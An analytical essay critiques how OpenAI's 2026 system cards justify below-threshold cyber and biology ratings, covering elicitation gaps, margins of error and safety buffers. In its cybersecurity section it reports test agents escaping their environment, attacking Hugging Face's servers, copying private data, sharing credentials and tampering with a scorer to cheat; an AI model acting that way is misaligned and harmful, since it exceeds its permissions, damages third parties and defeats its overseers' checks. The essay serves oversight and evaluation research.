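A symmetrical margin of error can extend past 100% when a score is near the top of the scale. The UK AI Security Institute gave Sol 95.0% on its expert hacking tasks, plus or minus 9.8 points, which puts the top of the range at an impossible 104.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 85.0%, plus or minus 11.6 points. The two ranges overlap, so the evidence that Sol is better at these tasks is modest.

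The way repeated attempts were scored matters more the closer the score is to the indicative threshold. On the DNA test, Sol beat the comparison method in 13.7% of 550 tasks. The indicative threshold is 90%, so no plausible amount of noise could have lifted the score to that level. Sol came much closer to the threshold on virus packaging, but OpenAI gives neither an interval nor the number of runs behind that score.

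## Read the lower-bound statement and ask for a margin

Anyone who checks a card for the model version, the set-up and the scoring will usually find some way the testers could have got a higher score. OpenAI acknowledges this in the GPT-5.6 card. It writes that its testing puts all three models below High in AI self-improvement, and in the next paragraph that "evaluations represent a lower bound for potential capabilities". It adds that more prompting or fine-tuning, longer rollouts, new ways of interacting with the model or different scaffolds could bring out behaviour that neither OpenAI nor its outside testers saw.

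OpenAI has published some version of this statement since at least the o1 card of December 2024, four months before the current framework. The wording has hardly changed in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August update to the July card, repeats July's sentence word for word, and the Astra card changes only "lower bound for" to "lower bound on".

The testing behind the sentence changed. In July, OpenAI adjusted one biology score for refusals and reported no helpful-only results for its own biology tests, although SecureBio tested a helpful-only version of Sol. For Astra, OpenAI published refusal-adjusted scores on all four tests for High in biology and ran a helpful-only version on three of its four tests for Critical. Better elicitation should have narrowed the gap between the measured scores and the model's real ability, but OpenAI attached the same caveat, so a reader can't tell from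 it whether OpenAI thinks the gap is one point or thirty.

One set of ratings lacks the lower-bound statement. On 22 September OpenAI added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card. It rates both models High in biology and cybersecurity, below Critical in cybersecurity and below High in self-improvement. The appendix refers readers to the main text for descriptions of the tests, so the statement presumably applies to these ratings too, but someone who reads only the appendix won't see it.

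### An upper bound and a lower bound in one document

The August update gave ChatGPT's paying users a slider for choosing how much effort Sol puts into a response. In the introduction, OpenAI says it ran safety tests, such as those for disallowed content, at the lowest effort it deploys, because that covers the vast majority of use. It ran the capability tests at maximum effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities", but twelve pages later it repeats the lower-bound statement.

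Both statements can be true, because they compare the score with different things. Write *f*(*e*, *m*) for the score at effort *e* with elicitation method *m*, which covers the prompts, tools and any extra training. OpenAI measured *f*(*e*<sub>max</sub>, *m*<sub>0</sub>), where *m*<sub>0</sub> is the method its own staff used. If more effort never hurts, then for every setting *e* on the slider:

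*f*(*e*, *m*<sub>0</sub>) ≤ *f*(*e*<sub>max</sub>, *m*<sub>0</sub>) ≤ the highest *f*(*e*<sub>max</sub>, *m*) over all methods *m*

The measured score is roughly an upper bound on what people can get by changing the effort setting, though OpenAI's models sometimes do worse at higher effort. A skilled attacker can also change the method, so for them the score is a lower bound. A capability verdict is about the attacker, so the introduction's "upper bound" isn't relevant to it.

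OpenAI uses the same phrase differently in the Astra card, where it counts refusals as successes to get "a conservative upper bound on performance". This bound accounts only for refusals. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra scored 63.33% as graded and 90% with refusals counted as successes. Fewer refusals couldn't raise its score above 90%, but better prompts or tools might still correct some of its wrong answers. When a card gives an "upper bound", it's worth asking which causes of a low score OpenAI has allowed for.

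### Better techniques next year, or better techniques today

In its framework, OpenAI treats any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. Scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving, so even the result of a perfectly run test would go out of date.

Taken at face value, the sentence in the cards means that people could get more out of the model now. It doesn't mention progress, and every method it lists was available on the day of the test. Somebody could have written more prompts, fine-tuned the model, let it run for longer or tried another scaffold.

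If the dog that sat down in front of the fence can't clear it today, the owner was right about the fence, but she should check again from time to time because somebody may leave a crate beside it by next year. If the dog sat down because the biscuit didn't tempt it, it can get over the fence this afternoon, and she was wrong from the start.

A below-threshold rating that is correct when published can become wrong as elicitation techniques improve. In its framework, OpenAI promises to watch for new techniques and reassess. That promise doesn't help if the rating was already wrong when published because OpenAI left out elicitation it could have done.

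The error described in the cards can only mean that the model is more capable than the tests showed, and OpenAI doesn't give its size. OpenAI might answer that the sentence in the cards only loosely restates the one in the framework, or that it is ordinary scientific modesty, since every measurement has some error. But ordinary measurement error can go either way, and careful reports include its size.

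The lower-bound caveat is consistent with a below-threshold rating. A lower bound can be close to the true value, as 4.9 is to 5, so OpenAI can aim to approximate a model's full capability and still call the result a lower bound. But the caveat and a low score don't establish that the model is below the threshold. If the measured score *s* is no higher than the model's real ability *c*, and *s* is below the threshold *t*, then *c* could be on either side of *t*.

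### The inference that would work

A below-threshold verdict is correct if the elicitation gap is smaller than the margin, *t* − *s*. Nobody knows the exact gap, so OpenAI has to add an allowance for it to the score, and the total must stay under the threshold. OpenAI must also justify the allowance, because a reader would have no reason to believe a bare statement such as "we assume a gap of five points".

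The best justification for a margin is a measured gain for the same model on the same test. For instance, OpenAI might give a second team a few weeks to beat the first team's score, then report how much the score rose and whether it was still rising when the team stopped. A gain measured on the same test with a related model is weaker evidence, and a gain from a different test is weaker still, but either is better than nothing. Gains from different changes can't always be added together. Removing refusals and adding a browser may fix separate problems, in which case both gains count in full, but the gains overlap if the browser mostly helps with questions that the model used to refuse.

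### ProtocolQA as an example

ProtocolQA is one of the four biology tests for High. It began as a multiple-choice test from FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science. Each question contains a commonly published laboratory protocol with a serious error added and a description of what went wrong in the experiment, and the test-taker has to give the fix. OpenAI turned 108 of these into short-answer questions, which are harder. It gave the test to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience, and made the 80th-percentile score, 54%, its indicative threshold.

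GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5%, which is 10.5 points short of the threshold, or about twelve more correct answers. This didn't affect Sol's rating, because Sol passed the other three tests and OpenAI rated it High. But the moderate shortfall makes this test a convenient example for trying out the inference.

In OpenAI's own testing, the treatment of refusals alone moved GPT-5.4's tacit-knowledge score by 18.8 points, more than the 10.5-point margin here. Since a single choice about elicitation or scoring can move a score that much, a margin of this size isn't necessarily safe.

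The 18.8-point figure doesn't show that Sol could reach 54% on ProtocolQA. GPT-5.4 is a different model, and the tacit-knowledge questions cover the stages of making a biological threat, a subject models are trained to avoid, while ProtocolQA covers common laboratory work. The figure is also a maximum.

The Astra card has better evidence. Astra scored 41.36% on ProtocolQA, or 45.37% with refusals counted as successes, a difference of four points. The same adjustment added about seven points on the virology test, 15 on a test of errors in unpublished protocols and 27 on the tacit-knowledge test. The effect of refusals thus depends heavily on the test, and it was smallest on ProtocolQA. Sol also seems to refuse dangerous biology prompts less reliably than Astra does, so refusals probably lowered its ProtocolQA score by less than four points.

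That leaves a margin of at least six points for everything else. OpenAI hasn't published a measured gain for better tools or a stronger setting on ProtocolQA, so the table uses some gains measured on other tests and models.

| Source of the gain | Where OpenAI measured it | Gain in points | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol's reported score | ProtocolQA | | 43.5% |
| Counting refusals as successes | Astra on ProtocolQA | 4.0 | 47.5% |
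| Web browsing | Deep research on the tacit-knowledge test | 4 | 51.5% |
| A setting with more parallel computing | GPT-5.5 Pro on biochemistry knowledge | 6.9 | 58.4% |

The total passes 54% at the last step, although no single gain would be enough. The sum is crude because Sol may already have had a browser, the gains may overlap, and a model that has run at maximum effort may have less to gain from extra computing. The table shows that plausible gains, all taken from OpenAI's own publications, are together about as large as the margin, but not that Sol's real ability is above the threshold. If OpenAI's verdict had depended on this test, OpenAI would have needed to measure these gains.

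Later models' results raise another doubt. The August version of Sol scored 44.14%, GPT-6 Sol 44.4%, and Astra 45.37% after the adjustment. Four models in a row have now scored within two points of each other, even though Astra is far stronger than the rest at many other tasks. Higher scores are possible, because about a fifth of the scientists scored 54% or more. Perhaps all the models lack the same hands-on knowledge, or perhaps something in the set-up holds them all back. Reading the failed answers would probably settle which, because it is easy to tell a model that misses the error from one that finds it but words the fix in a way the grader rejects.

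### Safety buffers

A company can also build the allowance into its policy by committing to act when a model is still a set distance below the danger threshold. This distance is called a safety buffer. Zach Stein-Perlman, who created AI Lab Watch, a website that assesses AI companies' safety practices, has criticised OpenAI's framework for not specifying one.

He is right that the main text gives no number, though a few provisions serve a similar purpose. OpenAI says it will start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, before any formal decision. It extends the extra safeguards for Critical models to those it forecasts will reach Critical, and it lets the Safety Advisory Group ask for deeper tests of a model that may be nearing that level. But OpenAI doesn't say how close "nearing" is, and only the promise to start work applies to a model just short of High,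 so that model can still go on sale without the safeguards.

Other companies have been more specific. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), and at least every three months. It intended its tests to give warning early enough to cover the gap between rounds of testing. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, took a similar approach, using a sixfold increase in effective compute and three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both companies have since revised these policies, so the numbers are examples of how to specify a buffer. Each company's latest text gives its current commitments.

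Buffers of this kind mostly protect against growth in the model and new techniques between rounds of testing, which is the risk described in OpenAI's framework. They don't directly cover a badly run test, and nobody has a formula for converting a fourfold increase in compute into points on ProtocolQA. Even if OpenAI copied either policy, it would still have to justify an allowance for each test. The advantage of a written buffer is that the company has to decide in advance what counts as too close.

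In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Stein-Perlman reviewed reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and argued that the companies usually don't explain why their results, which often look strong, mean that a model is safe. He also argued that the companies draw out too little of what their models can do, and that outsiders can't tell how much they miss.

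OpenAI's 2026 cards partly address his criticisms. For each biology test, they state the indicative threshold and its source, so a reader can see which result would have counted as dangerous. His criticism of elicitation still holds. The refusal-adjusted scores and helpful-only results in the Astra card are an improvement, but they measure only part of the gap.

### How OpenAI could defend its verdicts

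For two of the Critical tests in the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI set the indicative threshold roughly where it expects the danger to begin, which leaves no buffer. It chose 30% for predicting which proteins bind, after surveying 20 experts, because it expects a sudden shift in capability once success at each step of an experiment passes a fairly high level. Its reason for the 90% threshold on the DNA test is similar. These reasons weaken the argument OpenAI could make that it sets its indicative thresholds early enough for a model just short of one to be safe, although the framework supports that argument by defining the thresholds as scores showing that a model *may* have reached a dangerous level.

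ProtocolQA's threshold isn't obviously early either. It is the score of a scientist who does better than four in five colleagues, while High is about helping novices, and a tutor with only average skill might help a novice a lot. But fixing published protocols is only part of what a novice would need, so a model could pass this test and still be of limited use. It's hard to say which consideration weighs more, and a verdict that relies on the threshold being early should explain why it is.

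Using several tests is a better argument, because a weak set-up on one matters less if others would catch the problem. In August, OpenAI revealed that it combines the three tests for Critical in biology by majority rule. Two had already come in below their thresholds, so it skipped the third, on virus packaging, which could no longer change the outcome.

Suppose there is a 20% chance on each of three tests that better elicitation would lift the model over the threshold, and that this happening on at least two tests would reverse the verdict. If the chances are independent, the probability of a reversal is about 10%. If all three tests share a flaw, such as a poor scaffold or a model that refuses, the probability is 20% because they fail together. OpenAI's tests share a developer, a model and often the same tools, so the true figure is probably in between. Adding tests helps most when different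 people run them in different ways, which is one reason to value SecureBio's results.

A majority rule also ignores how close each result was. The skipped test had the narrowest margin in July. Under the rule, the other two scores made it irrelevant, but only if those scores were secure.

For those two tests, OpenAI could point to its large margins. In August, Sol scored 5.27% against a threshold of 30% on the protein test and 12.55% against 90% on the DNA test, and nothing known about elicitation suggests that gaps this large would be easy to close. A large margin is the simplest good defence of a below-threshold verdict, but a bad test can also produce a very low score, so the margin should reassure a reader only if the test could have detected the capability. A month later, OpenAI retired both tests, partly because of doubts about whether the DNA test would measure real biological skill.

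OpenAI may also allow for weak elicitation by judgement. It says in the framework that it incorporates the uncertainty about elicitation into its assessments, and the Safety Advisory Group may well discuss it at length. The framework requires OpenAI to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of its recommendation. So if the group did make an allowance, there should be a written record. But outsiders have only the card. In the appendix on GPT-6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI says the group had enough evidence, taken as a whole, to recommend rating both models below Critical in cybersecurity, but it doesn't say how the group dealt with the possibility of weak elicitation. A paragraph on that would take OpenAI little effort and shouldn't help an attacker much.

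OpenAI could also point to its promise to reassess models after release, and there is some evidence that it does so. While preparing the Astra card, about two months after GPT-5.6 Sol's release, it ran Sol on three new tests for Critical in biology, and Sol stayed below the threshold on all of them. OpenAI published those scores as a comparison for Astra, but they are also new evidence about Sol. In the August update, however, it ran fewer tests than in July.

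Reassessment is more useful for a model that runs on OpenAI's servers, where the company can add safeguards or withdraw access, than for one like gpt-oss, whose weights are already public. But by then, even a hosted model will have been on sale for a while without the protections a higher rating would have required. OpenAI tracks these three categories partly because the harm would be immediate or impossible to undo, so allowing for a mistake beforehand is better than finding it later.

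The last defence is that OpenAI rates doubtful cases High as a precaution. In biology, it rated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna High even though each passed only two of the four tests. Sol scored 79.2% on the tacit-knowledge test, just below the 80% threshold. It's unclear whether the two models' tacit-knowledge scores count refusals as successes, but OpenAI chose the cautious rating either way.

The drawback of precaution is that safeguards sometimes block harmless users, as OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-5.6 card. Precaution also covers only some of the ratings. Rating a model High as a precaution adds no support for the claim that it is below Critical, and in self-improvement OpenAI rated GPT-5.6, Astra and the two smaller GPT-6 models below High.

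Under section 3.3 of the framework, low scores are enough for a below-threshold rating. OpenAI has publicly applied a stricter standard once, when it strengthened its controls on Astra because it could not yet rule out Critical cyber capability. Under that standard, doubt about a capability is enough to trigger protection, and OpenAI must rule the capability out before rating a model below the threshold.

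## Worked verdict on cybersecurity: GPT-5.6 Sol rated below Critical

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026, it rated the model High in cybersecurity and said it had ruled out Critical. Later that month it discovered that its models, including Sol, had broken into another company's servers. On 1 September it rated Sol's successor, Astra, Critical. A reader can therefore check the July rating against much more evidence than the card contained.

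A model is Critical if it can either exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given a broad goal. To rule out Critical, OpenAI needs evidence that Sol can do neither.

### The search for a working exploit

The GPT-5.6 card lists only one cyber test for Critical, VulnLMP. Many of OpenAI's other cyber tests use puzzles or known flaws. In VulnLMP, Sol got the source code of widely used, hardened software, including browsers, and had to find new flaws and turn them into working attacks. The scaffold let it pursue many lines of investigation at once over long periods. A separate verifier decided what counted as success. It treated a crash only as a lead, and Sol had to provide reproducible proof to get credit for anything more serious.

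Sol kept up research campaigns for several days, reproduced crashes and explained their causes. In its best runs, it gained some control over a hardened program, such as the ability to read or change memory it should not have reached. Security researchers call this an exploit primitive because it is a building block for a working attack. Sol gained an exploit primitive from one flaw that GPT-5.5 could only use to crash the program.

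But Sol never produced a full-chain exploit, an attack that works from start to finish. OpenAI attributes this to poor judgement in developing exploits. Sol struggled to choose the leads worth serious effort, to turn crashes into control, and to discard bugs that led nowhere.

OpenAI treats the result as evidence for High and against Critical. The case for High is secure because Sol did the things OpenAI describes, but the case against Critical rests on something Sol didn't do. Its strength therefore depends on how thoroughly OpenAI tested for that capability.

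### What OpenAI left out about the search

OpenAI doesn't say how many software projects it chose, how many runs Sol made on each, or how much computing it used beyond calling the amount high. Without the number of runs, readers can't work out how high Sol's success rate could plausibly be despite the failures. If it failed all of ten runs, the rate could plausibly be as high as 26%.

OpenAI also doesn't say which version of Sol it ran in VulnLMP or how often that version refused. This is less worrying than it sounds. In its first post on the July break-in, OpenAI (2026) said that it estimates its models' maximum cyber capabilities without the filters that customers face, and that the models in the evaluation discussed there had reduced refusals. That was a different test, but OpenAI probably prepared Sol the same way for VulnLMP. A model that often refused would also be unlikely to keep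 up a hacking campaign for days.

OpenAI writes in the card that Sol produced no working exploit of critical severity "in standard configurations" and did not "independently" produce a full chain. This wording leaves open whether Sol succeeded against a project with some of its protections switched off, or finished a full chain with a person's help. Neither would make Sol Critical, since the definition requires hardened targets and no human help, but either would mean that Sol was closer to the threshold than the result suggests.

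The third phrase, that Sol worked in campaigns "supervised and redirected over time", is more favourable to the verdict. If people did the redirecting, Sol fell short even with help that the definition of Critical excludes. If the scaffold did it, Sol was working without human help and the phrase only describes the software.

VulnLMP has no numerical score, so the margin below Critical can't be compared with the elicitation gap in points. The margin is the distance from an exploit primitive to a full exploit chain. An expert might estimate how often a better scaffold or a larger budget would close that distance, but OpenAI gives no such estimate and no results from a second scaffold or budget.

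OpenAI extends the verdict to Terra and Luna because they are smaller and did worse than Sol on easier tests, such as its capture-the-flag challenges. This is a reasonable inference, since finding flaws in a puzzle takes some of the same skills as finding them in a browser. Terra and Luna are also cheaper, so an attacker could make more attempts for the same money, and a lower score per attempt doesn't by itself show that they are less dangerous. On ExploitGym, though, Sol also got better results than either for a given number of tokens. If the verdict on Sol is right, the verdicts on the smaller models are probably even more secure.

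### What the outside testers found

The security company Irregular ran Sol on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that require the model to find and exploit unknown flaws in current off-the-shelf software and hardware. OpenAI published the results in the card.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 of 44 | 5 of 44 |
| Medium | 5 of 80 | 10 of 77 |
| Hard | 3 of 69 | 4 of 67 |
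| Elite | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 |
| All | 11 of 205 | 19 of 197 |

The number of challenges differs between the models because Irregular didn't always have the devices it needed. In its 19 successes, Sol found flaws including one that let read-only users change and delete data in a widely used database, and another that let a malicious app read other apps' data on a common mobile operating system. GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws. Irregular concluded that Sol was about equal to GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger, and that it still had trouble with hardened targets.

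Sol's 19 successes show the minimum it can do. Its score of zero at the Elite level looks more like an upper limit, but a success rate of up to 28% is still plausible after nine failures. OpenAI's Astra card reports that Astra also solved none of the seven Elite challenges in Irregular's later tests, and that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still rated Astra Critical, based on other evidence. Since a Critical model can score zero at the Elite level, Sol's zero can't show that Sol is below Critical.

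The same card reports that Sol solved 34 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges (15%), up from 19 of 197 (10%) in July. OpenAI doesn't explain the increase. Irregular may have added easier challenges, improved its scaffold or raised its budgets. Sol's average on Irregular's longer attack scenarios hardly changed, which is a reason to suspect that the added challenges were easier. But if the increase came from a better scaffold or larger budgets, the July test missed about a third of what Sol could do.

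The UK AI Security Institute tested Sol on simulated company networks, which it calls ranges. The first requires a 32-step attack, which Sol completed in seven of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts according to its own card and two of ten according to the GPT-5.6 card, perhaps because the institute tested GPT-5.5 again.

The second range has more protection, including antivirus software on every machine, although the institute considers the two about equally difficult overall. Sol did not complete it in ten attempts, but it reached step 21 of 23 in three of them, so it might well finish with more attempts or a larger budget. These failures are therefore poor evidence that it can't complete the range.

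From these results the institute judged that Sol could attack "at least small scale enterprise networks" with weak security, if it already had access and was directed to attack. It also said that its test ranges are materially simpler and smaller than real company networks. The institute didn't test Sol on a large, well-defended company network, so the results don't show whether Sol could break into one.

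So neither outside test sets an upper limit on Sol's capability. The testers saw that Sol could exploit unknown flaws in ordinary products and take over small, poorly defended networks. Critical differs from this mostly in requiring hardened targets, and the definition quoted in the card doesn't explain "hardened". VulnLMP tested hardened software, which is relevant to the first half of the definition. The July card has very little evidence on the second half, which is attacking a hardened target given a broad goal.

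### Whether the Hugging Face attack changes the verdict

An attack on Hugging Face's production systems looks like the missing evidence. On 8 July, the day before OpenAI published Sol's card, agents taking an internal hacking test escaped from their isolated environment onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, looking for a way to pass the test. OpenAI did not link the attack to its models until 20 July.

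The July verdict could hardly have accounted for this, but a reader in August should have asked which models were responsible. OpenAI names two in its technical report on the incident. An internal research model, comparable in scale to Sol, carried out the main break-in. OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it. Sol had a smaller part. One Sol agent repeated an exploit that had already worked and ran code on a Hugging Face server, but the system denied its attempts to get much further. Other Sol agents copied small amounts of private data, in one case with a password-like credential that another agent had shared.

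Outside investigators reached a similar conclusion. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026) published a summary under the same title. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The evidence suggested that Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

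These two accounts aren't fully independent, because the investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Their remit didn't cover the extent of the break-in or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. A share of activity also doesn't measure skill, since 5% of the activity could in principle include the hardest steps, but OpenAI's description of what Sol's agents did gives no sign of that.

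The argument for counting the attack against Sol's rating starts with OpenAI's own conclusion that autonomous agents can work together and "successfully attack hardened production environments". Nobody directed the agents, and their goal was only to pass a test. This is close to the second half of the definition of Critical.

However, the research model carried out most of the attack, and Sol's agents joined after it had started. The attackers also relied partly on credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, so Hugging Face was probably an easier target than a well-protected browser. On balance, the attack is weak evidence that Sol was Critical. It is much more direct evidence about the research model, which has no public capability verdict to check. The attack isn't evidence about Astra's rating. An unreleased model from Astra's family did take over some of OpenAI's systems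 on 19 July, but OpenAI says that model was distinct from Astra and took no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The attack matters more for the elicitation premise. The agents shared discoveries, credentials and tools, so one could start where another had stopped. An attacker could set up the same arrangement on purpose, and OpenAI expects some to do so. Among the July tests, VulnLMP comes closest to this arrangement because it ran parallel lines of investigation. But OpenAI doesn't say whether those lines shared what they found, and it may have used far fewer agents than the attack's 1,200. Nobody has published a test of what a group of Sol agents that size could do without the research model.

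The research model was about the size of Sol, and OpenAI had trained it for persistence and teamwork. In July, OpenAI described it as "even more capable" than Sol. Similar training might make Sol a much better attacker, although the two models may differ in other ways that OpenAI hasn't disclosed. Attackers would need Sol's weights to do this training.

Greenblatt reports that within about four hours the agents had worked out a general way to cheat on the test, and some tried to tamper with the scorer. VulnLMP's separate verifier is a sensible protection against this, but it mainly stops a model from getting credit it hasn't earned, and the danger for a below-threshold verdict is that a model gets too little. If Sol had produced a working attack that the verifier failed to recognise, the attempt would have counted as a failure.

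OpenAI didn't change Sol's rating after the attack. On 7 August, when it knew about the attack, it repeated that it had assessed Sol at High, but didn't say whether the attack had played any part in that assessment. On 18 August, it announced closer monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for every model "of Sol capability or higher". It had previously concentrated on monitoring the uses it considered riskiest and left some others unmonitored. OpenAI now treats any model as capable as Sol as dangerous enough to monitor during testing, even if the model is below the Critical threshold.

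### How Astra reached Critical

OpenAI first said on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, citing its evaluations from the previous few days and expert opinion. In *Path to Astra* on 1 September, OpenAI cited new evidence and rated the model Critical.

Some of this evidence came from ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest effort that OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training. In one task, for example, Astra failed with the flaw it had been given and succeeded by recalling a different published one. So OpenAI built a new version with 20 severe flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol and used far fewer tokens.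 It also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attacks.

The stronger evidence came from tests that OpenAI's experts supervised on real, hardened software. Astra took control of a browser and then ran commands on the underlying computer. It also turned an ordinary user's access to a hardened operating system into full control. Sol had failed to produce working exploits of this kind in VulnLMP.

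OpenAI describes the conditions of these tests in the Astra card much more fully than it had described VulnLMP. Astra ran in the standard version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at the Ultra effort setting, with web access, the source code, common research tools and up to 64 subagents. The experts could watch for safety and check the results but couldn't give Astra ideas or steer its research. The first browser attack took 29 hours. Experts then found that the browser had lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that release. Astra broke the operating system within 12 hours.

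OpenAI says the results in *Path to Astra* reflect the access it gives defenders under its Daybreak Blue programme, which has fewer restrictions than the ordinary product. It repeats the lower-bound statement in the Astra card, but this doesn't weaken the Critical rating for either Astra or GPT-6 Cyber. A reader who doubts these ratings should ask instead whether the successes were real and the targets were hardened.

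That question is worth asking about Astra because Irregular saw no successes against fully hardened targets, while OpenAI's experts saw two. Irregular may have set harder targets or used a stricter standard for "hardened". It also ran its tests without public internet access, which OpenAI's experts allowed. If these conditions explain the difference, a capable outside tester missed the ability that decided Astra's rating, and could have missed it in Sol too.

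### What Astra's results say about Sol

In the Astra card, OpenAI reports several tests that both models took, and Sol did much worse on all of them.

| Test | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all levels | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular's long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Working out how programs function without source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
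| Breaking software like that in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

The last row, Sandbox Bench, is the most useful. OpenAI built this test after Sol's release, and Sol solved only one of its 22 challenges, all but one of which involve flaws that were unknown to the software's makers. OpenAI says it doesn't rely on this software alone for its security, so the targets may be easier to break into than a browser. That makes Sol's low score a better sign that it was not close to Critical.

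The time Astra needed also supports the July verdict. Astra finished its browser attack on the public release in a total of 41 hours, while Sol had worked on hardened software for days. Unless Sol's scaffold was much worse, a lack of time probably wasn't all that held Sol back.

But the comparison shows only that Astra is well ahead of Sol. If Astra is above the threshold, Sol could be above it too. OpenAI doesn't report putting Sol through the expert-led tests that decided Astra's rating, and it has retired VulnLMP in favour of those tests and its newer benchmarks. So, as far as OpenAI reports, the two models never took the same test of the ability that separates High from Critical.

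Astra's browser attack also makes the phrase "in standard configurations" look more important. Astra first succeeded against a weakened browser and needed only 12 more hours to break the public release. If Sol broke a weakened target in July, more computing might have been enough for it to break the standard configuration too. OpenAI should say whether Sol broke any weakened targets.

### Which premise was strongest and which was weakest

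The third of the four premises behind the July verdict, that Sol's results fell short, had the best support. A separate verifier checked Sol's work in VulnLMP, and Irregular independently found that Sol had trouble with hardened targets. Sol's later score on Sandbox Bench also supported this premise.

The premise that the tests track the dangerous capability was strong for the first half of the definition and weak for the second. In VulnLMP, the model has to attempt almost exactly what the first half describes. Few of OpenAI's tests match a dangerous capability this closely. In biology, for example, OpenAI has to rely on predictions about harmless viruses. For the second half, which covers attacks on a hardened target given a broad goal, OpenAI had only results from small or poorly defended networks and whatever it could infer from VulnLMP.

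The fourth premise, about where the threshold sits, is hard to check because OpenAI did not say in the card what VulnLMP result would have made Sol Critical. The definition refers to "many" hardened systems, so one full chain against one project would presumably have fallen short. If OpenAI would still have treated a single full chain as a warning, it set the threshold early. Its treatment of Astra suggests it would have, since there it cited successes against only two hardened targets.

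The elicitation premise was the weakest. OpenAI described a serious effort, with long runs and a lot of compute, but it published no run counts or budgets, reported no second scaffold, and didn't estimate how much better elicitation might add. Later evidence makes Sol's rating more likely to be right than the card alone did, but it doesn't show how close Sol came to Critical. OpenAI could test this by giving Sol the same unpatched versions of the browser and operating system that Astra attacked, with the same 64 subagents and Ultra setting, and could then publish how far Sol got.

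## Worked verdict on biology: below High until 2025, below Critical in 2026

OpenAI rated its models below High in biology until July 2025. Since then it has treated its flagship models as High but below Critical. The rating used to depend on how much a model could help a novice, and now depends on how much it could help an expert.

### From Medium to High

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, and rated it Medium on the old four-step scale. OpenAI judged that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but couldn't give novices hands-on laboratory skills. In December it also rated the finished version, o1, as Medium.

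Luca Righetti, who researches AI and biological risk, argued in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024) that the published results didn't establish the o1-preview verdict. He wrote that o1-preview did at least as well as experts on multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols, a result OpenAI hadn't made clear. OpenAI gave no human score for the tacit-knowledge test, so the model might already have matched experts there. The model did worse than experts on a set of DNA-cloning problems, but it lacked tools that the experts had, and a novice working with it might have done much better.

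OpenAI doesn't seem to have answered Righetti directly, but its o1 card in December gave human scores for the tacit-knowledge test. These let readers compare the model with experts on that test, but didn't show what a novice could do with the model's help, which was what the rating was about.

In February 2025, OpenAI still rated deep research Medium, but it warned that several biology tests suggested its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known threats. In April, it rated o3 below High in its first system card under the current framework. On 17 July, it treated ChatGPT agent as High.

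### What changed between o3 and ChatGPT agent

The *ChatGPT agent System Card* describes the product as a model from o3's family that can do multi-step research, operate a visual browser, run code in a terminal with limited network access, and access outside data such as a user's Google Drive. But o3 could already browse the web, run Python and analyse images. A novice with a failed experiment would probably gain less from the new tools than from good advice.

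The model may have improved in those three months, but the clearest change was in the burden of proof. In July, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High as a precaution, while writing that it didn't have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' published policies, has preserved this wording. In April, OpenAI had also been uncertain about o3 but had rated it below High. By the July standard, o3 might well have been High too, since OpenAI had built deep research on an early version of it and had already said that its models were close to the threshold.

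OpenAI hasn't applied the new burden of proof to the Critical threshold in biology. It concludes from a model's failures on the tests that the model doesn't need to be treated as Critical. Under the majority rule it used for GPT-5.6, a model could pass one of the three tests and still stay below the threshold.

### The three tests behind the July verdict

A model reaches Critical in biology if it helps an expert create a highly dangerous new agent, or if it completes the whole engineering cycle without human help. OpenAI expects the design of new pathogens to be an important bottleneck, so it tests models on harmless kinds of biological design.

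| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Indicative threshold | How OpenAI set the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus packaging | 0.529 | 0.600 | Advice from internal and outside experts; preliminary |
| Protein binding | 7.6% | 30% | Survey of 20 experts and staff judgement |
| DNA design | 13.7% | 90% | Survey of 20 experts and staff judgement |

OpenAI justifies the 30% threshold by arguing that errors compound. If a project needs five successful steps and each works 30% of the time, the whole project works 0.24% of the time. But an expert who can see that a step has failed can repeat it. A step takes about three tries on average at a 30% success rate and about 13 at 7.6%. The project would take about four times as long at the lower rate, which might not stop a patient, well-funded group. The right threshold therefore depends on how easily an expert can detect and repeat a failed step, which OpenAI doesn't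 discuss.

### Guessing beats the models at protein binding

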